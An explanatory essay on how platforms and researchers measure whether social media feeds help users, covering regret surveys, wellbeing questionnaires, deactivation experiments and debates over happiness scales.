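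Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If the clips aren't moreish at all but interest system 2 for longer, with q at 0.95, the user watches 20 clips and gains 40. Raising p to about 0.91 in the original example also produces 20 clips, but a gain of only 10. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Maximising engagement can also fail without any moreishness, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

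Surveys can help here even if few people answer. If the net benefit users report after sessions rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but very moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example, p is 0.8 for someone who wanted ten clips and watched 14. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the gap between intended and actual use, since it is zero for anyone who never uses the platform.

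Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that system 2 is right. In their model, every clip watched after the point where system 2 would stop is a pure loss, however much the user enjoys it. If the man wanted to stop at ten but had fun until eleven, the model counts that extra hour as wasted, while Kahneman's original method would count it as a gain. A survey meant to measure benefit as the model defines it would have to capture system 2's judgment, and a question about how much fun the last clip was might not do that.

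### What he would want if he knew everything

Even a thoughtful person can want the wrong thing out of ignorance. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible.

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a solution in 1986. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) summarises it as the view that something is good for a person if their fully informed self, thinking about their actual situation, would want them to want it. Railton's example was a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids. The advice has to be for the real Lonnie because the informed one may have quite different needs.

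This account suggests that neither of the man's answers about his evening is fully informed. At ten o'clock he doesn't know how tired he will be, and at breakfast he no longer vividly remembers how much he enjoyed himself. A survey could get a better-informed answer by showing him how long he watched, how he rated the clips at the time, how he slept and what he had planned to do instead, and then asking whether he would want the evening to go the same way again. That takes several minutes and a lot of personal data, so a platform could only do it with a few willing people.

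Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the informed self has to know what each is like from the inside. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* describes the options Sobel considers. If the informed self only hears about the lives, it misses what can only be learned by experience. If it lives through them one after another, the earlier lives change how the later ones feel, so someone who has been rich can't find out what a modest life is like for a person who has known nothing else. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it may reach conflicting verdicts, with no way to tell which is correct.

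Gwern replies that this objection succeeds only if the informed self must never make a mistake. A rough ranking may be good enough, as it is in everyday decisions. The objection is also much weaker when comparing ways to spend one evening than when comparing whole lives, because most people have tried both watching videos and reading a book. It gets stronger again for habits, because a man who has spent every evening on his phone since he was 15 can't easily find out what he would have been like otherwise.

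In 1995, Connie Rosati raised a different worry, that taking in all that information vividly might require a different personality, and that the resulting person's preferences might have no authority over the original person. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* similarly describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the idea that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. If the man's informed self had absorbed all of world literature and found every short video trivial, the man might fairly doubt that this judgment was relevant to him.

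Shemmer argues that the informed self is also limited by what it could reliably tell the real person, because it can't sensibly want him to have a desire he has no rational way of acquiring. This is a reason for a survey to give the man facts he can understand and use, such as his own bedtime, rather than a perfect description of a life he has never lived.

The discussion of *Against utilitarianism* includes an objection from David Enoch (2005) about why we should seek informed answers at all. People put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and the batteries wouldn't matter. Similarly, giving the man more information makes sense if he could be wrong about how good his evening was. But if his opinion makes the evening good or bad, it is unclear why the opinion he would have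 with more information should overrule the one he has now.

One possible reply is that the man would probably want his informed answer to count. People who learn that they ordered something based on false information often wish they had known, and ask to change their order. If he feels the same way about his evenings, his own wishes give the platform a reason to prefer his informed answer. The platform could check by asking him whether he wants to see the record before he answers.

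## What does a report of regret measure?

Asking about regret seems an easy way to get a considered judgment. To regret an evening of videos, someone has to look back on it and compare it with how else they could have spent it. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) quote the psychologists Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters, who call regret "a comparison-based emotion of self-blame". People feel it when they realise or imagine that they would be better off now if they had decided differently.

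Economists have a formal version of this comparison. Cho, Choi and colleagues, in *Reflect, not Regret*, use one based on the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. In simplified form it is

regret = value of the best alternative − value of what happened

with no regret if the result is zero or less. Suppose an hour of videos is worth 6 to a student. On the night before an exam, an hour of sleep would have been worth 9, so the regret is 3. On a long train journey, the best alternative is looking out of the window, worth 4, and there is no regret at all. The videos are the same in both cases. A platform whose regret scores rise in May may have a worse feed, or it may just have a lot of users with exams. And someone who is lonely and has little else to do may never regret videos they barely enjoy.

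Zeelenberg and Pieters also distinguish regret over a decision from regret over its outcome. Someone who opens TikTok at midnight to avoid writing an essay may regret the decision even if the videos were funny. Someone who sets aside Saturday evening for a well-reviewed documentary has made a sensible decision, but may regret the outcome if the film is dull. A better recommendation would have helped the documentary viewer, but funnier videos might have made things worse for the person avoiding the essay. Guo and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session", which they deliberately worded to cover both kinds of regret.

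Regret also changes with time. In 1995, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec showed that people at first regret what they did more than what they failed to do, but that this reverses in the long run. A prompt right after a session is well timed to catch "I shouldn't have watched that". It will miss "I never learned the guitar", because the practice lost in one session is trivial and matters only when it adds up over years. It also misses regret about what the feed left out, since a user can't regret missing a friend's wedding photos until they hear about the wedding some other way.

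### What people regretted in four field studies

Most of what we know about regret and phones comes from small studies that follow people for a week or two. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (*Before You Scroll Again*, 2026), Guo and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues asked about regret. Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (*What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, 2018) instead asked how much people felt they had spent their time on something meaningful.

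| Study | Participants | Length | What they rated | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates | One week | Regret over 1,445 social media sessions, from 1 to 7 | After each session |
| Guo and colleagues | 17 adults in the US | One week | Regret over 3,946 uses of any app, from 1 to 7 | At the end of the day |
| Cho and colleagues | 29 people in South Korea, nearly all students | One week | Which parts of 4,069 sessions they regretted | Within five minutes |
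| Lukoff and colleagues | 45 adults in the US | Two weeks | Meaningfulness of 2,230 uses of any app, from 1 to 7 | After closing the app |

Guo and colleagues recorded the most detail. When participants opened an app, they gave their reason, and software then took a screenshot every five seconds. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to sort 34,313 screenshots from social media apps by what the person was doing. Its labels matched those of human coders on 79% of a test sample.

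People most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended content or comments. They felt less regret about viewing posts from accounts they followed, and the least about searching and sending messages. They also felt the most regret when they opened the app with no specific goal, less when they wanted to browse social media, and the least when they wanted to get something done.

Cho and colleagues showed people a timeline of the session they had just finished and asked them to select any parts they regretted. People regretted at least part of about 27% of sessions, and in 60% of those, they regretted only part. Someone might be glad they answered a friend's message but regret spending the next ten minutes on suggested posts. If asked a single question about the whole session, they would have to average the two.

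Some of this regret was about the visit itself rather than any post. Participants described opening Facebook again five minutes after the last visit, finding nothing new, and regretting having looked. A company can't fix that by ranking posts better, because there were no new posts to rank.

Studies disagree about which apps people regret using most. In a South Korean study, participants regretted at least part of 42% of Instagram sessions but only 22% of YouTube sessions, while Ahmed and colleagues found the highest average regret for YouTube, at 3.8 out of 7. The difference may come from the people, the years or the method. The method could matter because Instagram sessions may include more features, which would give people more chances to regret at least one. Guo and colleagues found that the app made no significant difference to regret after accounting for users' intentions, activities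 and time spent.

These samples are small, and some favour heavy users. Ahmed and colleagues sought people who spent more than an hour or two a day on social media, and Cho and colleagues sought people who used at least three of four popular apps daily. Collecting many sessions from each person only partly makes up for a small sample. Ahmed and colleagues collected 1,445 sessions from 21 people, one of whom supplied 17% of the sessions. About 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people, so for estimating average regret, these sessions are roughly as informative as 100 sessions from 100 different people.

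The other 80% of the variation was either between sessions of the same person or noise, so regret isn't simply a trait of anxious or strict people. This makes it more useful for comparing sessions.

Lukoff and colleagues' results look similar, but they measure meaning, which is different from regret. People found an app less meaningful when they used it out of habit (by 0.68 points on the seven-point scale) and when they used it to browse social media rather than to get things done (by 0.67 points). Ahmed and colleagues asked about both meaning and regret, and the answers correlated at only −0.18, so each explains about 3% of the variation in the other.

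Lukoff and colleagues' interviews suggest one reason. A man who worked in customer service used his phone to calm down after customers swore at him, and a father of three played phone games to relax without leaving the kitchen. Neither needed his phone use to be meaningful, and neither had an obvious reason to regret it.

### Is it the time, or losing control of it?

Ahmed and colleagues' main finding is that regret is more strongly associated with staying longer than intended than with the length of the session. After each session, participants rated how much time they had spent compared with what they had intended, from "much less" to "much more". This rating correlated with regret at 0.48, while the session's actual length correlated with it at 0.20. When the researchers put both measures into one statistical model, the coefficient for length fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the coefficient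 for the rating fell only from 0.76 to 0.72.

It makes sense that people feel better about a planned 40 minutes than about a planned ten that turned into 40, but there are two reasons to doubt that the difference is as large as these figures suggest.

People rated their regret and the gap between their intended and actual time on the same form, at the same time, whereas their phones recorded the length of each session. Someone who is annoyed with themselves may decide that they stayed longer than they meant to, whatever they had intended. Half of the sessions lasted less than a minute and a half, and few people plan the length of such a short visit. The researchers would need to ask about intentions beforehand to rule out this bias. Guo and colleagues did ask beforehand, though about purpose rather than time, and purpose still predicted regret. So intentions probably do matter, even if people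 exaggerate their effect in hindsight.

The other problem is that people overrun by staying longer. If someone plans ten minutes and stays for 40, the extra half hour adds to both the length and the gap. A model that holds the gap fixed therefore leaves out much of the harm from the extra time. The result shows that length is a poor measure of regret when we know what people intended, but not that long sessions are harmless.

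The other studies give length a larger role or leave it untested:

- Guo and colleagues found that longer sessions brought significantly more regret, even after accounting for people's intentions and activities. They had no measure of intended time, so length may partly have stood in for it.
- Cho and colleagues' participants complained in interviews about watching "just a bit more" until it was very late, but the researchers didn't test the effect of length.
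- Ahmed and colleagues cite Lukoff and colleagues as having found that length didn't predict how meaningful a session felt. But the model that Lukoff and colleagues report covers type of use, motivation and time of day, and doesn't include length.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people feel more regret when they stray from their purpose. In sessions opened to communicate, average regret was 2.87 when people only communicated and 3.02 when they also did something else. Sessions opened to browse social media averaged 3.95. These figures suggest that regret depends much more on why people open an app than on whether they stray from that purpose.

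The method may partly explain the small effect of straying. A single screenshot of anything other than messaging was enough to count a session as strayed. In the test sample, GPT-4o recognised about 94% of messaging screenshots. A one-minute session has about 12 screenshots, so if the errors were random, more than half of one-minute sessions spent entirely on messaging would have counted as strayed. These errors would hide some of the real difference between sessions that strayed and sessions that didn't.

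Regret theory also predicts more regret when a session displaces something valuable. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was about 0.3 points higher at night, after accounting for session length, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.58. They interpret this as regret over lost sleep. But their "night" ran from midnight until 10 am, so it also included people who were scrolling during breakfast or missing a lecture. Regret was 0.18 points higher when someone had just been using a work app, but the range was −0.09 to 0.42, so there may be no effect.

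The interviews support the prediction better. Several participants said they felt most regret when they were avoiding a task, and that they had known it at the time. They regretted opening the app, and no choice of posts could have made that decision much better.

A platform can record how long someone stayed, but not how long they meant to stay or what they were avoiding. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict whether someone would regret a session more than usual, using phone data available before it began. For people whose answers weren't in the training data, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Including some of a person's own answers raised it to 0.73. A platform would also have data from the session itself, so it might predict regret more accurately.

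### Is regret just guilt about screen time?

People often hear that scrolling is a waste of time. They may report regret because they think a sensible person would feel it, even if they enjoyed the session and had nothing better to do.

*Why we feel regret and guilt about using digital technology*, by Schoetensack, Ogden and colleagues, draws on interviews with 150 people aged 19 to 80, 25 from each of six European countries. The interviewers asked about free time and the role of technology in it, but not about guilt or regret, which participants brought up themselves. Participants described starting to use technology without meaning to, going on for too long and seeing things they hadn't wanted to see. They then judged the time unproductive, passive, unhealthy and inauthentic.

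The researchers separate regret from guilt, which people feel when they think they have broken a moral standard, either their own or society's. Society's standard often appears in newspapers and everyday conversation, in phrases such as "digital junk food" and "brain rot". Schoetensack and colleagues suggest that reducing guilt and regret may require changes in how the media portray digital free time, as well as changes to the apps.

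People mentioned guilt without being asked, which makes it more likely that they really feel it. But the interviewers did ask them to describe their ideal free time and how their actual free time differed from it, and to imagine free time without technology. These questions prompt something very close to the comparison that produces regret. We also can't tell from the interviews how much of someone's regret comes from other people's standards.

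The field studies don't settle whether reported regret reflects people's own experience or a norm they have learned. People regretted some uses of their phones much more than others, which a simple belief that screens are bad wouldn't explain. But most people think better of messaging a friend or finishing some work than of watching videos that an app has picked, and regret followed the same order. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, LinkedIn had the lowest average regret, at 1.7 out of 7. LinkedIn also has a feed, but using it looks like work. It may be more useful than Instagram, or just more respectable, and relatively few of the sessions were on it.

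Cho and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own participants, who were students at a top university during term and may have been especially sensitive to lost productivity. A retired person might watch the same videos and not regret it.

Researchers could separate these explanations better by showing one random group an article about "brain rot" and another an article about the value of rest, then letting both groups use their phones as usual. If the first group regretted similar sessions much more, reports of regret would depend heavily on what people had recently heard about phones.

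Even then, the regret may reflect what a person values, because people learn most of their values from others, including the value of keeping promises. A man who has absorbed the idea that evenings are for his children, and agrees with it when he thinks it over, has good reason to regret spending two hours on his phone. If he would drop the idea after a calm conversation about it, his regret is much weaker evidence of what he values.

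### Can the question create the regret?

Someone who puts down their phone and starts cooking may not compare the last 20 minutes with anything. A question about regret asks them to make that comparison. Surveys may therefore create some of the regret they record.

The field studies gave people extra information for the comparison. Cho and colleagues' prompt showed how long each part of the session had lasted, and Guo and colleagues showed people their own screenshots. One participant in Cho and colleagues' study said that if a summary showed he had spent ten minutes on the news feed, he would think he hadn't even meant to look at it. The researchers accept that such summaries could cause regret in the short run, but they expect them to help people change their habits.

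Being asked about their phone use can also make people think better of it. After two weeks of prompts, one participant in Lukoff and colleagues' study realised how "glued" she was to her phone, but another found that he used his more productively than he had thought. The researchers never asked twice about the same use of an app because they expected the first question to distort what followed.

None of the four studies compared people who got many prompts with people who got few, so the size of the effect is unknown. In Ahmed and colleagues' phone-data model, the day of the study was among the more useful predictors of regret. That may be because repeated questions changed people's ratings as the week went on, but a deadline shared by several of the students could also have changed them.

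A survey question can create some of the regret it records, and whether this is a fault depends on what the survey is for. A company that wants to know how often users already feel regret will get too high a figure. A company that wants users' considered judgment needs the question to make them think, and the regret may be well founded even if it's new. But they have to think about the right things, and a summary that shows the time they spent but not what they enjoyed will push them towards regret.

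Regret that people first feel the next morning is also hard to measure. Cho and colleagues' prompt disappeared after five minutes. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was unrelated to how long people took to answer, but they had excluded answers given more than an hour after the session.

### Mozilla's reports and X's "unregretted user-seconds"

In Mozilla's collection of regretted YouTube videos, the volunteers decided for themselves what counted as a regret. Many of the reports concerned misinformation, violence or hate speech. Someone who reports a hateful video may be sorry to have seen it, or may just want Mozilla to know that YouTube recommended it. The students in the field studies mostly regretted lost time. Both groups used the word "regret", but a platform could remove every video that Mozilla's volunteers reported without reducing the time that the students regretted losing.

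Mozilla's best-known figure, that 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos, is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the videos watched were recommended. YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. If they accounted for a similar share of the videos watched, about 70% of the reports would concern recommended videos even if those were no more regrettable than any others. Mozilla's finding that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for is more informative, because it compares rates. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern. It may partly reflect the decision to watch rather than the video itself, since people who search have a reason for watching.

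Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has made regret part of the company's stated goal. In January 2025 he wrote that X aimed to "maximize unregretted user-seconds", and complained that negative posts were increasing the time people spent on X but not the time they didn't regret. The obvious reading is

unregretted time = time spent − time regretted

Counting unregretted time would be an improvement on counting time alone. Suppose one feed keeps people for 30 minutes that they don't regret, and another keeps them for 60 minutes, of which they regret 40. The second feed scores higher on total time, but the first scores higher on unregretted time, by 30 minutes to 20. If people regret only 20 of the 60 minutes, though, the second feed scores higher on both measures, with 40 unregretted minutes to 30. The company would then meet its goal of increasing unregretted time while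 also adding 20 minutes that people regret.

The result also depends on how much viewing each question covers. Suppose someone watches 40 three-minute videos, doesn't regret any of them, and then regrets the whole evening. Asking about each video gives 7,200 unregretted seconds, and asking about the evening gives none. Nobody regrets individual seconds, so X would have to choose a larger unit, and that choice could decide whether the figure goes up or down.

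X has not published a definition of a regretted second or a method for counting them. The ranking code X released in March 2023, before Musk's post, scored posts by predicted actions such as likes, replies and reports, but did not predict regret. Reports of posts and requests to see less of something could be rough signs of regret. But a user could regret spending two hours on posts that were each acceptable without having a reason to report any of them.

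## Can wellbeing questionnaires show whether a product is good for its users?

People can regret an evening on their phone without being less happy with their lives. They can also enjoy most evenings while gradually losing touch with their friends. To study such effects, researchers usually give people wellbeing questionnaires, which are about the person instead of the product. Psychologists and doctors wrote the most common ones before social media feeds existed.

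| Subject | Questionnaire | What people answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction With Life Scale | How far they agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to ideal | 5 to 35 |
| Mood | Positive and Negative Affect Schedule | How strongly they feel ten pleasant and ten unpleasant emotions | 10 to 50 for each set |
| Loneliness | Three-item UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated | 3 to 9 |
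| Depression | PHQ-9 | How often nine symptoms, such as poor sleep, have bothered them in the past two weeks | 0 to 27 |

The same person can do well on one questionnaire and badly on another. Someone with a good job and a happy marriage may be satisfied with life and still feel anxious every day. The depression questionnaire measures signs of illness, so a healthy person may already score close to 0, leaving little room for the score to fall if an app makes them happier. When rating life as a whole, people tend to think about health, money and family, which a new feed is unlikely to change within a few weeks.

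### Why the averages hardly move

To compare results from different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation of the answers. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. The average would rise by the same amount if one person in ten moved up by a point and nobody else changed.

Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than this over one to six months. An experiment needs a lot of answers to detect such a small effect:

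answers per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. When d is 0.05, each group needs about 6,300 answers. If only 2% of people reply, the platform has to survey about 315,000 people in each group. Asking the same people before and after the change helps, because researchers can adjust for how happy each person was at the start. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, about half as many people are enough.

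In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, such as conversations between friends. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. The survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.018 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size, or 0.03 if only a tenth of the people were in the group without the change. The change therefore probably didn't make the average user much happier or unhappier over those six months.

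A minority could still have been much worse off. If a change lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation for 3% of users and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by 0.015 standard deviations, which even this survey could easily have missed. Facebook had about 2.3 billion monthly users then, so 3% would be about 69 million people.

Experiments of this kind also miss effects that reach everyone. When a platform changes its ranking, publishers may change what they post, and people in the comparison group see those posts too.

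### Asking about bad experiences

Questions about specific bad experiences are more sensitive than wellbeing questionnaires, and changes to ranking often shift the answers. Meta's TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey), for example, asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation or other problems in the previous seven days.

Suppose a new filter cuts the share of users who report bullying from 10% to 8%. Detecting that takes about 3,200 answers per group. If being bullied lowers a person's life satisfaction by half a standard deviation, the same filter raises average life satisfaction by only 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 157,000 answers per group. Life satisfaction requires more answers because the average also includes everyone the filter didn't affect, and their answers vary for many other reasons.

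Results at Instagram fit this pattern. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't change. In a 2020 experiment, recent changes to the app didn't reduce the share of users who reported bullying, but the bullying they reported was less severe, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

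These surveys can also detect harm that software misses. A joke about someone's weight may be harmless from a friend but cruel from a former partner, and a program that analyzes only the words can't distinguish the two.

Outside researchers can ask the same questions about several platforms. The Neely Social Media Index, for example, surveys a nationally representative sample of American adults. *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, a post by the team behind the index, reports that over a four-week period, 23% of Twitter users saw content they believed could increase hate, fear or anger between groups, and 17% saw content they believed could increase the risk of violence. Both figures were much higher than on other platforms.

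Twitter had said that more than 99% of the content people saw was healthy. This may not contradict the survey. Someone who sees 50 posts a day sees 1,400 in four weeks, and if 0.5% of those are hateful, they see seven hateful posts.

The answers depend on what users consider harmful. When Neely asked Twitter users what they had seen that was bad for the world, some mentioned transphobia, and one complained about the fuss over a beer can with a rainbow on it. Two people on opposite sides of an argument can each report the other's posts as harmful, so a platform might improve its figures most easily by showing less politics of any kind. The questions also cover only harm, so a platform could eliminate every problem on the TRIPS list and still offer its users little of value.

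### Paying people to leave

Removing a product is a much bigger change than adjusting its ranking, so the effect on wellbeing should be easier to detect. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) studied removal among American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked people how much they would want to be paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Among those who wanted less than $102, they randomly assigned some to stay off for four weeks, with payment, and others to stay off for only 24 hours.

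*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that two of the same researchers helped lead with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. The team offered some people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards they asked participants how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and combined the three answers into an index.

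| Experiment | Time away | People | Improvement in overall index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Four weeks, compared with one day | 1,637 | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks, compared with one | 17,802 | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks, compared with one | 13,480 | 0.041 |

People felt slightly better without the product in all three cases. The plausible range for Facebook in 2020 is roughly 0.03 to 0.09. The Instagram result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political.

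The average effect in the 2020 results was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect was 22% as large as the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. That is a small benefit for one person, but far more people use Facebook than have therapy.

Comparing heavy and light users is a poor substitute for these experiments. In the 2018 data, heavy Facebook users had lower wellbeing than light users, and the gap was about three times as large as the effect of leaving. Some people probably use Facebook more because they are already lonely or depressed.

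The results also depend on what people did with the extra time. Software on some participants' phones in 2020 showed that about three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube rather than with time offline. If all these apps were equally bad for people, the experiment would have found no effect.

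Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations without Instagram, while no other group improved even half as much. This fits public concern about Instagram and young women. But the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and differences this large between the groups would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

In 2018, the result depended partly on how the researchers asked. Life satisfaction over the past four weeks rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Happiness reported by text message during those weeks rose by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the question, and these increases could all be due to chance. People may have remembered their time away as better than it felt, or the text-message answers may have been too noisy to show the effect.

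About 80% of the people who left for four weeks agreed that it had been good for them. Yet the typical user wanted $100 to leave for that long. Having left once lowered the price people wanted for another four weeks by only about 14%, compared with those who had stayed. Allcott and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether the survey answers or the prices are the better guide to people's welfare.

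Both experiments also relied on volunteers willing to leave for a modest payment. In 2020, fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. Someone who depends on Facebook to keep in touch with family abroad would probably have refused, and might have felt much worse without it.

### Meta's own study, and what people expected

Meta had run a similar study itself, called Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. The study became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other companies (*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2025). Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.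 The districts allege that Meta then ended the research and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

Some staff disagreed. The Jakarta Post (2025) quotes one researcher as writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet would look like the tobacco industry hiding what it knew about cigarettes.

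Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study had shown only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said Meta had designed the study to overcome such expectations, but stopped after a pilot showed that the design didn't work.

In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the court has since refused to dismiss one district's case before trial, but that ruling doesn't settle whether the study was sound. Neither LegalReader nor Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025) gives the size of the effects, so for now the study adds little to the published experiments. If Meta released the data, other researchers could check whether only people with a low opinion of Facebook had improved.

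Stone's objection applies to every experiment of this kind, because people know whether they have left Facebook. A drug trial can give half the patients a dummy pill, but "we don't have a sugar pill for Facebook", as the economist Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on both published experiments, told Nieman Lab (2024). Someone who expects a break to help may relax because of that expectation, or may feel no different but choose a higher number.

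The researchers could partly test a related worry, that people say what they think researchers want to hear. In 2018, 62% of participants either thought the team had no particular agenda or weren't sure whether it had one. The effects didn't differ significantly for those who thought the team wanted to show that Facebook was bad. In 2020, the comparison group also left for a week, so everyone knew they were in a study about leaving. Neither step helps much if people sincerely expect to feel better after leaving.

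Two other findings are harder to explain by expectations. Christina Sagioglou and Tobias Greitemeyer reported in 2014 that people expected 20 minutes on Facebook to improve their mood, but those randomly assigned to use it felt worse. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that its arrival lowered an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Those students weren't in a Facebook experiment, and there was hardly any media narrative about it yet. But Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the result may not apply to the current product.

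### Does a 7 mean the same thing to everyone?

Some researchers doubt that wellbeing scores are reliable enough for any of these comparisons, because something as minor as the weather may change how people judge their whole lives. In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that students phoned on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than those phoned on rainy days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, apparently because the students then realised it was affecting their mood.

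The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered and found no reliable link. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests of whether mood changes life satisfaction, and the effects were small or absent.

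The order of the questions can affect wellbeing scores more than a product does. Angus Deaton (2012) found that Americans who had just answered questions about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.3 standard deviations, or five times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. A company that adds questions about bullying to the start of its yearly wellbeing survey could therefore see scores fall for reasons unrelated to its product.

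An experiment avoids most of this problem by asking both groups the same questions in the same order, but some of it may remain. The 2020 survey was mainly about politics, and people who had spent six weeks away from Facebook may have reacted more calmly to the political questions.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Surveys record only the order of the answers. We know that "very happy" is better than "pretty happy", but not by how much, and the size of the gap can decide which group is happier on average. Here is a made-up example:

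| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20% | 30% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 35% |
| Very happy | 20% | 35% |
| Average if the answers count as 0, 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Average if the answers count as 0, 1.5 and 2 | 1.30 | 1.23 |

Group B is happier if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is as big as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Group A is happier if the first step is more than 1.5 times as big as the second. The answers can't show how big either step is.

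Bond and Lang proved that if happiness in each of two groups follows a normal distribution, as standard methods assume, some way of stretching or compressing the scale will reverse which group has the higher average happiness, unless both groups have exactly the same spread. They also examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them, using scales they considered plausible.

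A larger difference takes more stretching to reverse. Suppose people who leave Facebook are 0.06 standard deviations happier than people who stay, and the standard deviation of their happiness is 5% smaller. To reverse the order, each step of one standard deviation would have to be worth at least 3.4 times as much as the step below it. In the 2020 experiment, Republicans scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than Democrats. With the same difference in spread, reversing that gap would require each step to be worth nearly 19,000 times as much as the one below, which is absurd. Bond and Lang's objection is therefore most serious for small differences, such as the effects of social media products.

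Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) replied in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* with about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia over several years. The less satisfied people were with their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a fall from 8 to 7 raised the chance of leaving by roughly as much as a fall from 4 to 3. This suggests that the steps on the scale are not wildly unequal.

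The study doesn't prove that the steps on the scale are equal. If people needed a lot of extra unhappiness to change their answer at one end of the scale, but were also slow to act on unhappiness at that end, the two distortions could cancel out and still produce a straight line. Even so, the study makes the extreme stretching needed to reverse a large difference look much less plausible. The mild stretching that could reverse a tiny difference is harder to rule out.

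People may also use the same scale differently. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested this on about 3,350 people with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone, such as rating the life of a person in a short description. If Anna gives that life 80 out of 100 and Ben gives it 60, Ben probably uses lower numbers in general. If Anna rates her own life 75 and Ben rates his 65, Ben may well be happier than Anna. The researchers found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics, and correcting for them changed some standard results.

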